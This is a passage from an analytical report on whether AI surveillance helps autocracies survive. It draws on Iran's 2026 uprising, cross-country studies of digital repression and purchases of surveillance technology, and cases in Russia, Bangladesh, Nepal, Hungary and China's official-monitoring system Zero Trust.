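In September 2022 a young woman named Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her for wearing her headscarf improperly. People protested across the country under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom", and hundreds died in the crackdown. Afterward, the state relied more and more on phones and cameras to enforce the headscarf law.

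### Warnings by text message

Iran had bought some of the technology before the protests, at prices almost any government could afford. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) describes leaked contracts for FindFace, Russian facial recognition software that reached Iran in 2019. Under a 2020 licence that cost about €80,000, the software was supposed to identify any of 100 million faces in recorded video in under three seconds. A 2021 contract, for about €180,000, covered live recognition on 200 cameras.

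Enforcement in cars depends on an app called Nazer. The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission obtained a copy of the app, which works in three steps (*Report of the independent international fact-finding mission*, 2025).

1. A police officer, or a volunteer whom the state has vetted, sees a woman without a headscarf in a car and enters the number plate, place and time.
2. The system flags the car to the police and immediately texts a warning to its registered owner.
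3. If the owner ignores the warnings, the police impound the car.

None of this requires AI, because a person spots the woman and the number plate identifies the owner.

Pedestrians are harder to identify. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026), agencies in Isfahan combined cameras with contactless card readers and devices that imitate phone masts to identify nearby phones. By May 2025, women on foot in Tehran and Mashhad were also receiving warnings by text. The texts gave no time, place or evidence. Some went to male relatives, and some women received them without having left home.

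Between late June and early September 2025, the authorities also closed more than 50 cafés, restaurants, shops and wedding halls for serving women without headscarves. The closures gave other owners a reason to police their customers.

### Did women comply?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many women obey the headscarf law. The UN investigators found that many women and girls across Iran still went out without a headscarf. A stricter law, with prison terms of up to ten years, was due to take effect in December 2024, but Iran's Supreme National Security Council suspended it.

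The state did not seem to think cameras and text messages were enough. UN News (2025) reported that the morality police had returned to the streets, and in October 2025 a Tehran official announced plans to use 80,000 trained volunteers as enforcers. But failures of the technology may not explain the defiance, since President Masoud Pezeshkian had promised looser enforcement and leaders disagreed about how far to go. Some women must also have covered their hair to avoid losing their cars, and they would not appear in reports of defiance.

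Another weakness of the warning texts is that they arrive after passers-by have seen the woman's bare head. They punish her without hiding her discontent, and preference falsification works only while discontent stays hidden.

### The uprising of January 2026

On 28 December 2025, after the currency collapsed, merchants in Tehran's Grand Bazaar began protesting about the economy. The protests spread to all 31 provinces, and many protesters soon demanded the end of the Islamic Republic. President Pezeshkian at first promised to listen. On 3 January the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said rioters should "be put in their place".

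Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, called for protests on 8 January, and millions of people came out. That evening the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) cites credible reports that the killing escalated shortly afterwards. Witnesses in and near Tehran saw security forces fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds. By 16 January the protests were mostly over.

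Estimates of the death toll differ more than tenfold. The first two in the table appear in that UN report, and the third comes from the British government's *Country bulletin Iran*.

| Who made the estimate | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans, an Iranian state body | 3,117 | Includes security forces and 690 people it called "rioters" |
| HRANA, a human rights news agency based in the US | More than 7,000 | Up to 6,500 protesters and at least 200 members of the security forces |
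| Estimates summarised by the British government | About 12,000 to 20,000 | Mostly protesters, to mid-January |
| Local health officials, in press reports | 30,000 to 36,500 | Protesters killed on 8 and 9 January |
| International Centre for Human Rights, a campaign group | At least 43,000 | The protests up to 20 January |

HRANA documents cases individually and still had thousands under review, so its figure is probably too low. Outsiders can't check the highest estimates, partly because the shutdown hid much of the killing.

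### Did monitoring give warning?

No public evidence shows that surveillance warned Iran's leaders of the uprising. Their first moves look improvised. Pezeshkian offered talks the day after the protests began, and Khamenei appointed a new deputy commander of the Revolutionary Guards two days later. Parliament did not hold a closed session on the economy and the protests until 8 January.

Iran's leaders hardly needed AI to know that people were angry, however. Official figures put inflation at 42 per cent in December, and food prices had risen by 72 per cent. Like Bulgaria's leaders in 1989, they may have known about the discontent but been unable to afford a remedy. The timing of the first protests was harder to foresee, as in East Germany, but Pahlavi had publicly announced the date of the largest ones.

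The shutdown then deprived the state of much of its own online monitoring. Since about 2013 Iran had been building a domestic network and blocking foreign services, which pushed people towards Iranian apps that officials could watch more easily. In January the government disconnected even the domestic network to stop people from coordinating, though this meant giving up reading what they wrote. Cameras can keep recording during a shutdown, and software can search the footage later, but it cannot search posts that people never wrote. The leaders would have had to rely more on reports from the security forces, who had reason to play down both the size of the crowds and the number of people they had killed.

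### Did it deter people?

In late December, some protesters received a text saying that the authorities had noted their "presence at illegal gatherings". The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026) reports that researchers think the government found them through their phones' location data. The warnings may have kept some people at home, but the protests kept growing, and the largest crowds came out more than a week later.

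A text threatening "intelligence monitoring" is less frightening to someone who expects to be one of millions of protesters, unless the state can find people after they go home. One human rights group estimated that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February. If five million took part, as a European diplomat estimated, about one protester in 100 was arrested.

### Finding protesters afterwards

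The evidence that technology helped the state punish people is much stronger. The Irish Times reported that Iranians and a government security official described interrogations based on facial recognition and phone data. The official said the aim was to find the "leaders of the riots". Mahdi Saremifar, of the digital rights group Holistic Resilience, said the government ends up with a long list of names and can visit each person a month or two later.

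Nobody knows how many arrests began this way. Nima Fatemi, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Abdelilah and Métézeau, assumes that the police used FindFace in January, but nobody has been able to verify this. Fatemi points out that agencies can gather video from cameras and social media, take their time identifying people, and arrest them once the streets are calm.

The police also used simpler methods. Ynetnews' *Iran's crackdown continues* reports that agents made two sisters hand over their phone passwords, then took them from their home at 2 a.m., a week after they had joined a protest. One unlocked phone can reveal dozens of friends without facial recognition. Security forces also raided a hospital in Ilam and beat injured protesters there.

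The authorities can impose some penalties without sending officers. Holistic Resilience found that people who had posted about the protests lost their mobile service or had trouble with their bank accounts. Arab Times (2026) reports a lawyer's claim, based on families' accounts, that the authorities did the same to relatives and public supporters of protesters. In Iran a blocked SIM card can also cut a person off from banking and education.

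Tracing protesters afterwards can greatly raise the risk of joining a protest, as a hypothetical example shows. If 100,000 people protest and the police can arrest 1,000 that night, each protester has a 1 per cent chance of arrest. Now suppose cameras and phone records identify another 40,000, and the police arrest 500 of these a week for 20 weeks. The chance of arrest rises to 11 per cent. The number of officers limits arrests, but the state can block SIM cards automatically. If it does so for the other 30,000 people identified, the chance of some punishment rises to 41 per cent.

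Belarus has used the same approach over a longer period. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Belarusian security services used AI to search footage of the 2020 and 2021 protests, including blurred images and partly covered faces. Some people went to prison years after they had marched.

Tracing also harms people who did nothing. Iranians told reporters that facial recognition and location data had wrongly identified them, so the calibration dilemma applies here too. Tracing can also distort the state's information about opinion. UN investigators found that after Iran's war with Israel in June 2025, journalists and activists whose SIM cards the state had blocked had to delete critical posts, publish supportive ones or close their accounts to get the cards unblocked. Any later measure of opinion based on those accounts would have included coerced praise.

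### The regime since January

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed Khamenei. Donald Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. The next day the Revolutionary Guards sent people text messages saying the Guards would treat any action that disrupted security as cooperation with the enemy. Some Iranians celebrated Khamenei's death in the streets and others chanted from rooftops, but no uprising on the scale of January's followed.

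Khamenei's son Mojtaba became Supreme Leader on 8 March. Geddes and colleagues would probably count this as a change of leader within the same regime, like Mubarak's succession in Egypt. The state continued to punish people for the January protests. HRANA's *January 2026 Protests* reports the execution of one man, Mehdi Khanki, and prison and flogging sentences for two women. Fox News reports the execution of a 21-year-old karate champion detained during the protests.

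In early December 2026 the regime was still in power, though protests continued. *Iran Records at Least 48 Protest Actions in October 2026* (Hakam, 2026) reports that pensioners led the largest share of that month's protests. *Iran’s Truckers Defy Official Denials as Strikes Spread* (Galestan, 2026) reports a truck drivers' strike in several cities in late November, and *From Retirees to Truck Drivers, Iran’s Economic Protests* (Miller, 2026) describes continuing unrest on 3 December. All three appeared in outlets hostile to the regime, so their accounts are approximate at best. If they are broadly right, economic protests have continued in Iran despite the surveillance, as they have in China.

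### Violence or technology?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the regime survived in January by using live ammunition and foreign militias, not technology. Cameras, they write, had failed to make women obey the headscarf law and could not keep millions of people off the streets. The timing supports their argument, since the protests grew for almost two weeks despite the warning texts, then collapsed within about a week of the mass killings, before the police had time to trace most of those who took part.

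But this argument concerns how the uprising ended, and technology may matter more for whether another one begins. Hafezi (2026), in *Iran rounds up thousands in mass arrest campaign after crushing unrest*, reports that the arrests were meant to deter further protest. The general fear after a massacre fades, but those who marched in January can stay afraid for years because they don't know whether their names are in a database. People who expect the police to trace them may also refuse to join a protest while it is still small.

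Events since January don't show whether fear of cameras keeps people from protesting. People had good reason to stay at home in March anyway, since the security forces had just killed thousands and bombs were falling. Students did protest again from 21 February, which suggests that neither the killings nor the arrests had frightened everyone. A better test would compare towns that had many cameras with similar towns that had few, to see where people returned to the streets, but nobody has published such a comparison.

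Technology and violence also depend on each other. The text message of 1 March frightened Iranians because they had seen what the Guards did in January. It would have had little effect coming from a government unwilling to shoot. A government can use FindFace to get a list of names, but it still needs men who will make the arrests and, if a crowd forms anyway, obey an order to fire.

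## Comparisons across countries: technology purchases, survival and leaders who fell

Iran's rulers survived an uprising in January 2026, but an uprising in Bangladesh had ousted the prime minister in August 2024. Both governments monitored phones and cut off the internet. Researchers have to compare many countries, including those without major upheaval, to find out whether such tools make a regime last longer.

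### Digital repression and survival

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) made the best-known comparison across countries in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*. They extended the regime data of Geddes and colleagues to 2017 and added experts' yearly ratings of how far each government censored, monitored or shut down social media, filtered or shut down the internet, and ran its own social media. They combined these six ratings into one index. None of the ratings covers the use of AI, so a government could score highly with crude tools such as internet shutdowns.

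Of 91 authoritarian regimes that had lasted more than a year, 37 fell between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had much higher digital repression scores on average. Timing could explain some of that gap, because scores rose over the period and the survivors' averages include more of the later years. Suppose every regime's score starts at zero in 2000 and rises by 0.05 a year. A regime that falls in 2004 averages 0.1 and one that survives to 2017 averages 0.43, even though their scores were identical in every year that both were in power.

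Frantz and colleagues therefore also estimated each regime's yearly chance of collapse. They adjusted for the year, income per person, the state's technical capacity, citizens' online activity, how long the regime had lasted, and whether a military officer or an established party led it. They used the previous year's digital repression score, because experts' ratings for the year a regime fell might partly reflect what happened after the fall. The table shows the estimated effect of one extra unit of digital repression, which is slightly more than one standard deviation.

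| Outcome | What they compared | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any protest in a given year | The same regime over time | 4 to 6 percentage points less likely, from 58% |
| Amount of protest | The same regime over time | About 6 to 10% less |
| Collapse in a given year | Different regimes | 1.3 percentage points less likely, from 3.7% |
| Collapse in a given year | The same regime over time | Close to zero |

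A fall in the yearly risk from 3.7 to 2.4 per cent would lengthen the median life of a regime from about 18 years to more than 28. But the estimate was not statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues tried two other standard methods. It also disappeared when they compared each regime with itself over time, so there is no sign that a regime became safer by increasing its digital repression. Regimes that repress heavily online may have had other strengths all along.

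The lack of a measured effect is also weak evidence, because the data contain only 41 collapses. If high digital repression covered half of the years in the data and made no difference, each collapse would be equally likely to fall in a year with high repression or one without it. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 15 would still occur by chance more than one time in ten. A tool would have to prevent a large share of collapses for its effect to be distinguishable from chance.

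Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright (2020) went further in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, writing that digital autocracies had become "far more durable" than older dictatorships and less technologically skilled ones. They noted that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. Technology may not be the reason, because many fragile regimes collapsed around the end of the Cold War, leaving a sturdier group in place before most of these tools existed.

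Their evidence on protest is better than their evidence on survival, because the protest result holds when they compare each regime with itself over time. They also found that governments which increased digital repression tortured and killed more opponents. This fits Xu's finding that Chinese counties arrested more activists after buying surveillance systems.

### Why strong regimes may buy more technology

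A rich government with loyal police can afford more equipment and is also harder to overthrow. Suppose 100 strong regimes each have a 2 per cent yearly risk of falling and 100 weak ones each have a 6 per cent risk. If 80 of the strong regimes and 20 of the weak ones buy a monitoring system that has no effect, the buyers will fall at a rate of 2.8 per cent a year and the others at 5.2 per cent. The system will then appear to cut the risk almost in half.

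Adjusting for income removes part of this problem, but researchers can't adjust for an army's loyalty or a ruling party's ability to settle its disputes, because no dataset records them. Comparing a regime with itself over time removes differences that never change, but the results are still distorted if rulers buy equipment because they are frightened, shortly before they fall.

### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

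Sales records come closer to measuring AI than the experts' ratings do. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements and news reports and found 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related technology between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 of the deals and the United States in 215. The deals show what customers bought, which may differ from what they managed to use.

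Chinese companies were about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, after accounting for the pattern of China's other high-technology exports. American exports showed no such difference. The market has kept growing since the period covered by these data. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) reports a study finding that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance.

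Autocracies and weak democracies tended to buy facial recognition technology from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, an estimate close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Purchases did not rise in the two years before the unrest. Mature democracies did not show this pattern. Chinese arms sales also rose in years of unrest. The same researchers had earlier found that police in Chinese prefectures bought facial recognition technology after protests.

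Beraja and colleagues then compared autocracies and weak democracies by how much Chinese AI they bought during unrest. Of the 21 that bought an above-median amount, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. Only six countries made this transition. If those six were scattered at random among the 44, the heavy buyers would include no more than one of them about 11 per cent of the time.

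This comparison also measures something narrower than durability. A dictatorship that falls to a coup and becomes another dictatorship counts as no change, and some of the 44 countries started as weak democracies. Elections became less fair in countries that bought the technology during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues think a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the purchases and the decline.

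Other researchers doubt that Chinese technology makes its buyers more authoritarian. *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* (Ünver and Ertan, 2024) studied imports of AI and other high technology from 2010 to 2020. It found that Chinese exports were not associated with democratic backsliding, and that some buyers of American AI also became more authoritarian. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis on surveillance exports and protest, argues that scholars have substantially overstated China's export of digital repression. Beraja and colleagues' results partly support this view, since elections also seemed to worsen where governments bought American AI during unrest, though that estimate is less precise. What a government intends to do with the technology probably matters more than which country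 sold it.

### Has AI increased repression since 2021?

Digital repression has increased since these datasets ended. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, while the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. The average is the more useful figure because the number of countries above it would stay the same if every country's score rose by the same amount.

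Feldstein and Joshi regard AI as a big factor in the increase, because it has become cheap enough for governments with little technical capacity to use. That is plausible, but they do not test it against other explanations. Governments also introduced new laws and shut down networks in those years, neither of which requires AI. The increase also includes democracies such as the United States and Italy.

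No one seems to have published a study that separates AI from older digital tools and tests whether it helps regimes last longer. Researchers would need to know when each government began using a tool, how widely it did so, and what else it bought at the same time. They would also have to wait for enough regimes to collapse. At the rate in Frantz and colleagues' data, 60 authoritarian regimes would produce only about 11 collapses in five years, and language models good enough for monitoring and propaganda have been available to most governments for less time than that.

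### Does AI help would-be autocrats more?

The trade data fit the suspicion of Carrozza and colleagues, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), that AI helps would-be autocrats more than established ones. The data cannot confirm it, because Beraja and colleagues group autocracies with weak democracies. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues report that their research links digital tools to a higher risk of backsliding in fragile democracies. Again, this may be because leaders who already intend to weaken the courts and the press buy the tools. Having the tools is by itself a poor guide to intentions, since democracies also use surveillance technology repressively, according to Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026).

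There is also reason to expect the opposite, because software is most useful to a government that knows whom to watch and has people to act on its alerts. A new autocrat may lack both, unlike China's government. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that surveillance still depends on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey. That risk may be greatest for a leader who has only recently taken control of the police.

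PRIO's claim could be right even if AI helps create autocracies but doesn't help them last longer. Suppose that in a world of 160 countries, 1 per cent of democracies become autocracies each year and 4 per cent of autocracies become democracies. The number of autocracies will settle at 32. If AI raises the first rate to 1.5 per cent and doesn't change the second, the number will settle at about 44, even though autocracies last no longer than before.

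The best test would be to follow governments that had just begun to weaken their courts and press, and compare those that then bought AI with similar ones that did not. Researchers would record how many became autocracies and, separately, how long those autocracies lasted. For now, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis supported by a few cases.

### Detention before protests in Moscow

In Russia, an established autocracy, authorities in Moscow have used facial recognition to stop people before a protest as well as to find them afterwards. The cameras in Moscow's metro feed Sfera, one of six AI systems compared in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026). Preventive detention using Sfera takes roughly four steps.

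1. The police put someone on a watch list, for example because officers arrested him at an earlier protest.
2. Cameras in the metro compare passengers' faces with the list.
3. A match alerts officers at the station, who stop him.
4. They hold him for a few hours, question or warn him, and usually let him go.

On 12 June 2022, a national holiday, police stopped dozens of activists and journalists in the metro, according to OVD-Info, a Russian group that records political arrests. Many of them had no plans to protest that day. These false positives had few consequences for the police, because detaining someone for a few hours rarely makes the news.

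As in China, the cameras identify only people the police already know, and anyone can avoid the cameras by taking a bus. Moscow's system also depends on officers waiting in the stations, whom a government that buys only the cameras would lack.

Large street protests have been rare in Russia since spring 2022, but the cameras are only one possible reason. That March the government introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army, and hundreds of thousands of people left that year. Russia also filters online content with a text-detection system called Oculus, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026). Because all of this happened at about the same time across the country, nobody can tell how many protests the metro detentions prevented.

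The most serious threat to Vladimir Putin's rule in these years came from Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led a private army that the state had paid and equipped. In June 2023 he sent armed columns towards Moscow, but he called off the mutiny within about a day, after a negotiated deal. Facial recognition was little use against him because the Kremlin already knew who he was, and the danger he posed depended on whether soldiers would fight him.

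### Bangladesh, 2024

Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh since 2009. The main opposition party boycotted the elections of 2014 and 2024, and Frantz and colleagues classify Bangladesh as a dictatorship from 2014. In this report's terms, it was an electoral autocracy. It had one of the higher digital repression scores in their data, a little below Iran's.

Sheikh Hasina's government had a national centre for intercepting phone and internet traffic and a law under which police arrested people for online posts. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* also cites reports of AI-driven manipulation around elections in Bangladesh. There is little public evidence that the government used AI to summarise opinion or predict unrest.

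In July 2024 students protested against a quota that reserved 30 per cent of government jobs for descendants of people who fought for independence in 1971. Hasina badly misjudged the mood, whatever her agencies were telling her. She publicly likened opponents of the quota to the descendants of wartime collaborators, which brought many more students onto the streets. The government cut off the internet for several days, and security forces fired on crowds. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died.

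The killings turned a dispute about jobs into a demand that Hasina resign. At the start of August, army commanders decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina fled to India on 5 August and an interim government took over, so the regime fell along with its leader. Feldstein and Joshi emphasise young people with smartphones who spread anger about nepotism and self-dealing. That helps explain the size of the crowds, but the army's decision better explains why they won, since in Iran the security forces kept firing.

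Bangladesh partly tests the hypothesis, because it was authoritarian, had extensive digital controls, and fell to the kind of uprising those controls should prevent. The case is strong evidence that interception and internet shutdowns cannot save a ruler whose soldiers refuse to shoot, but much weaker evidence about AI, because nobody has shown that Hasina's government relied on it.

### Nepal, 2025

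Nepal was an electoral democracy with weak coalition governments. K. P. Sharma Oli had become prime minister in 2024 through a deal between parties in an elected parliament, and voters could have removed him at the next election.

In early September 2025 the government of Nepal's prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. Young people were already angry about corruption and had been sharing pictures of politicians' children living in luxury. On 8 September they marched in Kathmandu, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, but crowds burned the parliament building the next day and Oli resigned.

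The case provides almost no evidence on whether AI makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Nepal was not an authoritarian regime, blocking a website requires no AI, and the government had no publicly known large apparatus for monitoring opinion or writing propaganda. The case does illustrate that a government can provoke a revolt by closing the channels people use every day. An autocrat who relied on outright blocking might run the same risk.

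### Hungary, 2026

Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary since 2010. Some researchers classified the country as an electoral autocracy, while others considered it a badly damaged democracy. Opposition parties could campaign and the vote count was largely honest, but Orbán's allies controlled much of the media and his party had rewritten the electoral rules in its favour.

His government had Pegasus, spyware that can read everything on a phone, and journalists were among its reported targets. Pro-government groups spent heavily on online advertising and circulated AI-made videos attacking the opposition. These efforts fell short of Chinese-style mass surveillance.

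Orbán lost the election of April 2026 to Péter Magyar, a governing party insider until he broke with it in 2024. Feldstein and Joshi attribute the defeat to new channels of communication outside state-controlled media and the exposure of corruption. Years of weak growth and high prices had also hurt the government. Independent polls had shown Magyar's party ahead for more than a year, so Orbán must have had warning.

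Hungary is therefore a fair test of whether dominant propaganda protects a leader who still has to win votes, and it did not protect Orbán. It is barely a test of opinion monitoring, because Hungarians could tell pollsters what they thought at little risk. Orbán's defeat is also some evidence against PRIO's claim, since he was the kind of leader AI should have helped most. But one defeat after 16 years in power cannot show what would have happened without the tools.

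### The danger of choosing only failures

Bangladesh, Nepal and Hungary have become popular examples because their leaders fell, but cases chosen for that reason cannot show whether a tool reduces the risk of falling. Suppose 100 regimes use a system that halves their yearly risk of falling from 4 to 2 per cent. Two of them will still fall in an average year, and anyone who studied only those two would conclude the system had failed. Studying only China and Russia, where the regimes have survived, would be just as misleading in the opposite direction.

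A fairer method is to choose the countries before knowing how they turn out. Frantz and colleagues' ranking ends in 2017, which allows a rough version of this. Among regimes still in place that year, one of the ten highest-scoring had lost power by the end of 2024. This was Sudan's, where the army removed Omar al-Bashir in 2019 after months of protest. Two of the ten lowest-scoring regimes had also lost power by then, Armenia's after protests in 2018 and Botswana's in an election in 2024.

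The difference between one in ten and two in ten is too small to mean anything, and the two groups differ in far more than their technology. The first includes Saudi Arabia and North Korea, while the second includes several countries with regular multiparty elections. A useful comparison would match similar regimes and follow them for much longer. Changes of government also complicate the comparison, because the equipment often stays in place. Carrozza and colleagues note that once a state has connected facial recognition to its identity database, the system is difficult to remove, whoever is in power.

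## Using AI to watch and replace officials

The outcome in Bangladesh depended on a few army commanders, and coups caused more than a third of the regime endings that Geddes and colleagues counted. A ruler may therefore gain more from using AI to watch the people who work for him than from using it to watch the public. He may also hope that AI will let him manage with fewer of those people.

### Loyalty or competence

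In an earlier paper, *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin explained why rulers have trouble finding advisers who are both competent and loyal. An able adviser is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler will succeed, so he knows when betrayal is worth the risk. A mediocre one can't tell a strong plot from a weak one and stays loyal because most plots fail. Rewards and threats don't solve the problem, since the ruler can break his promises and can punish a traitor only if he survives. Many rulers therefore choose loyal advisers over competent ones.

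A made-up example shows what monitoring could change. Suppose plotters approach the chief adviser in one year out of ten, and one plot in five would succeed with his help. He gains 1 by joining a successful plot and loses 1 by joining a failed one. A mediocre adviser would lose 0.6 on average by joining (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1), so he refuses. An able adviser can tell which plots will succeed and joins only those, which brings the ruler down in 2 per cent of years. But he also governs better, cutting the ruler's yearly risk of falling for other reasons from 5 to 4 per cent.

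| Adviser | Other risks | Risk of betrayal | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Able | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Able, with AI that exposes three-quarters of betrayals in time | 4% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

Without monitoring, this ruler is safer with the mediocre adviser. If plots were half as common, the two advisers would be equally risky. This fits Egorov and Sonin's conclusion that weak and vulnerable rulers are the most likely to sacrifice competence. With good monitoring, he can employ the able adviser and also be slightly safer. The example assumes that the AI raises no false alarms and that nobody who runs it can betray him.

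### Zero Trust

China has tried something similar on its local officials. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies built a system that its researchers called Zero Trust. Chen describes how it worked in a February 2019 newspaper report, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*.

1. Discipline officials spent many hours marking suspicious patterns in old data, so that the system could learn what to look for.
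2. The system cross-checked more than 150 protected government databases and mapped each official's family and friends.
3. It looked for signs such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a public contract by someone close to the official.
4. It estimated the probability of corruption and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a threshold.
5. Discipline officials checked the result and decided what to do.

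The system could also catch false reports. If a county claimed to have built a village road, for example, the system could check satellite images. This partly answers the argument by Farrell and his co-authors that officials distort the data AI relies on. Such checks work best for claims about things that leave a physical or financial trace, and much less well for a claim that the villagers are content.

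By early 2019 Zero Trust had helped catch 8,721 officials, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. It covered only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote. One researcher told Chen that the coverage was limited to avoid provoking too much resistance, but officials resisted anyway. In Hunan province, Mayang and Li counties and the city of Huaihua had already dropped the system. A discipline official in Jiangxi province said nobody there handed over data willingly, though most complied under pressure. Others questioned whether any law allowed a computer to search sensitive records.

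In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) thinks Zero Trust "probably worked too well" for local governments to tolerate. That is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from people who built or used the system, who had reason to blame its troubles on its success. One of them also admitted that the system was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions, which would give an honest official grounds to object. Chen's report doesn't give an error rate.

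County officials could abandon a pilot project, but their resistance did not stop the national leadership from pursuing the use of AI against corrupt officials. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes new national guidelines for finding rigged bids, and reports that investigators in Zhejiang province detained a manager of state assets in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders. Kam (2025), in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, describes tools such as DeepSeek as part of the campaign. In January 2026 the party's discipline commission again promised more digital supervision, this time stressing that its use should follow the law, according to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026).

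None of this would necessarily expose a coup plot. Corruption leaves records such as bank transfers and contracts, but officers may plan a coup entirely in unrecorded conversations. Corruption files are more useful for removing a rival the leader already distrusts. Where many officials take bribes, the system may find evidence against most of them, and a person still has to choose whose case to pursue.

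### Officials who drag their feet

The officials who resisted Zero Trust may mostly have been protecting themselves. Other officials work slowly, leak documents or refuse to cooperate because they think their orders are wrong. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that they can do this because politicians cannot fully observe what they believe or do. AI is making officials easier to observe by combining records that used to be kept in separate systems, so a leader can identify and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal. Nagawa wants new legal protections for these officials.

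Suppose a clerk processes most passport requests in three days but takes a month over police orders to cancel dissidents' passports. A supervisor with hundreds of clerks might never notice. Software that compared processing times for the two tasks would detect the difference immediately, and the clerk would have to explain it.

Nagawa's argument probably matters most where a leader is still dismantling a democracy, because officials there have more independence to lose. That is a reason to take seriously Carrozza and colleagues' suspicion that AI helps would-be autocrats more than established ones. In an established autocracy, monitoring officials closely may also hurt the ruler. Chinese officials who feared punishment for Covid outbreaks locked down low-risk districts in 2022, and fewer people would have been angry if a few officials had quietly ignored the rules. Officials who know that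 software monitors their messages will also fill them with praise, so the ruler would face preference falsification among his own staff.

Monitoring could stop a clerk from quietly delaying orders, since this works only while nobody notices, but it might not stop a general from openly refusing to send in his troops. It could still reveal the general's doubts months before he refuses, giving the ruler time to replace him. In the next crisis, the new general would also have to decide whether to send in the troops.

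### Replacing people altogether

Gunitsky's essay summarises an article that he and the security technologist Bruce Schneier published in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2026. They argue that a ruler can use AI to replace subordinates as well as to monitor them, because once a machine does an official's job, nobody in that job can betray him. If this worked everywhere, a dictator would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence.

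Russian state media have already replaced a few people with AI. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist and that "the police won't search their homes". Gunitsky adds that such presenters won't run onto a news broadcast with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But Ovsyannikova was an editor at another state channel, Channel One, and stood behind the newsreader, so an artificial newsreader would not have stopped her. A programme made entirely by computer has no studio to run into, though someone still controls what goes on air.

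The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of hereditary monarchies, has much larger plans. In 2026 its prime minister announced that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would take over half of federal government operations within two years. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister told a forum in Moscow that AI could replace half of his country's officials. The UAE's statement is a target and the Russian one is a prediction, so neither shows how much government work AI does now.

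Even if the UAE meets its target, the number of operations AI handles will be a poor measure of the ruler's security. Suppose a government renews 999,000 licences a year and makes 1,000 decisions about arrests. It could give 99.9 per cent of these operations to AI and still leave every arrest decision to people. Automating the licences might save money and reduce bribery, but licensing clerks are unlikely to overthrow a ruler. The ruler would still depend on the army commanders and security chiefs, who could stage a coup.

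### Engineers and foreign suppliers

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that automation would free a ruler from unreliable people. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler cannot judge their work. He would depend on fewer people but understand less of what they did. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and later auctioned the throne. The engineers can decide which threats the system flags and what the ruler sees, possibly without anyone in the palace noticing. In the example of the able adviser, monitoring reduced the ruler's total risk from 5 to 4.5 per cent. If dependence on engineers added more than half a percentage point, he would have been safer with the mediocre adviser and no AI.

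Russia's treatment of its programmers is their evidence that regimes know about this dependence. When IT specialists began leaving the country in 2022, the government deferred their military service, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. That September, it also exempted IT workers from its call-up of reservists. Gunitsky reasons that a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep all of them. The policy shows that programmers were hard to replace, but it is weak evidence that the Kremlin feared or depended on the few who ran its surveillance, because Russia also needed programmers for its banks, phone networks and weapons.

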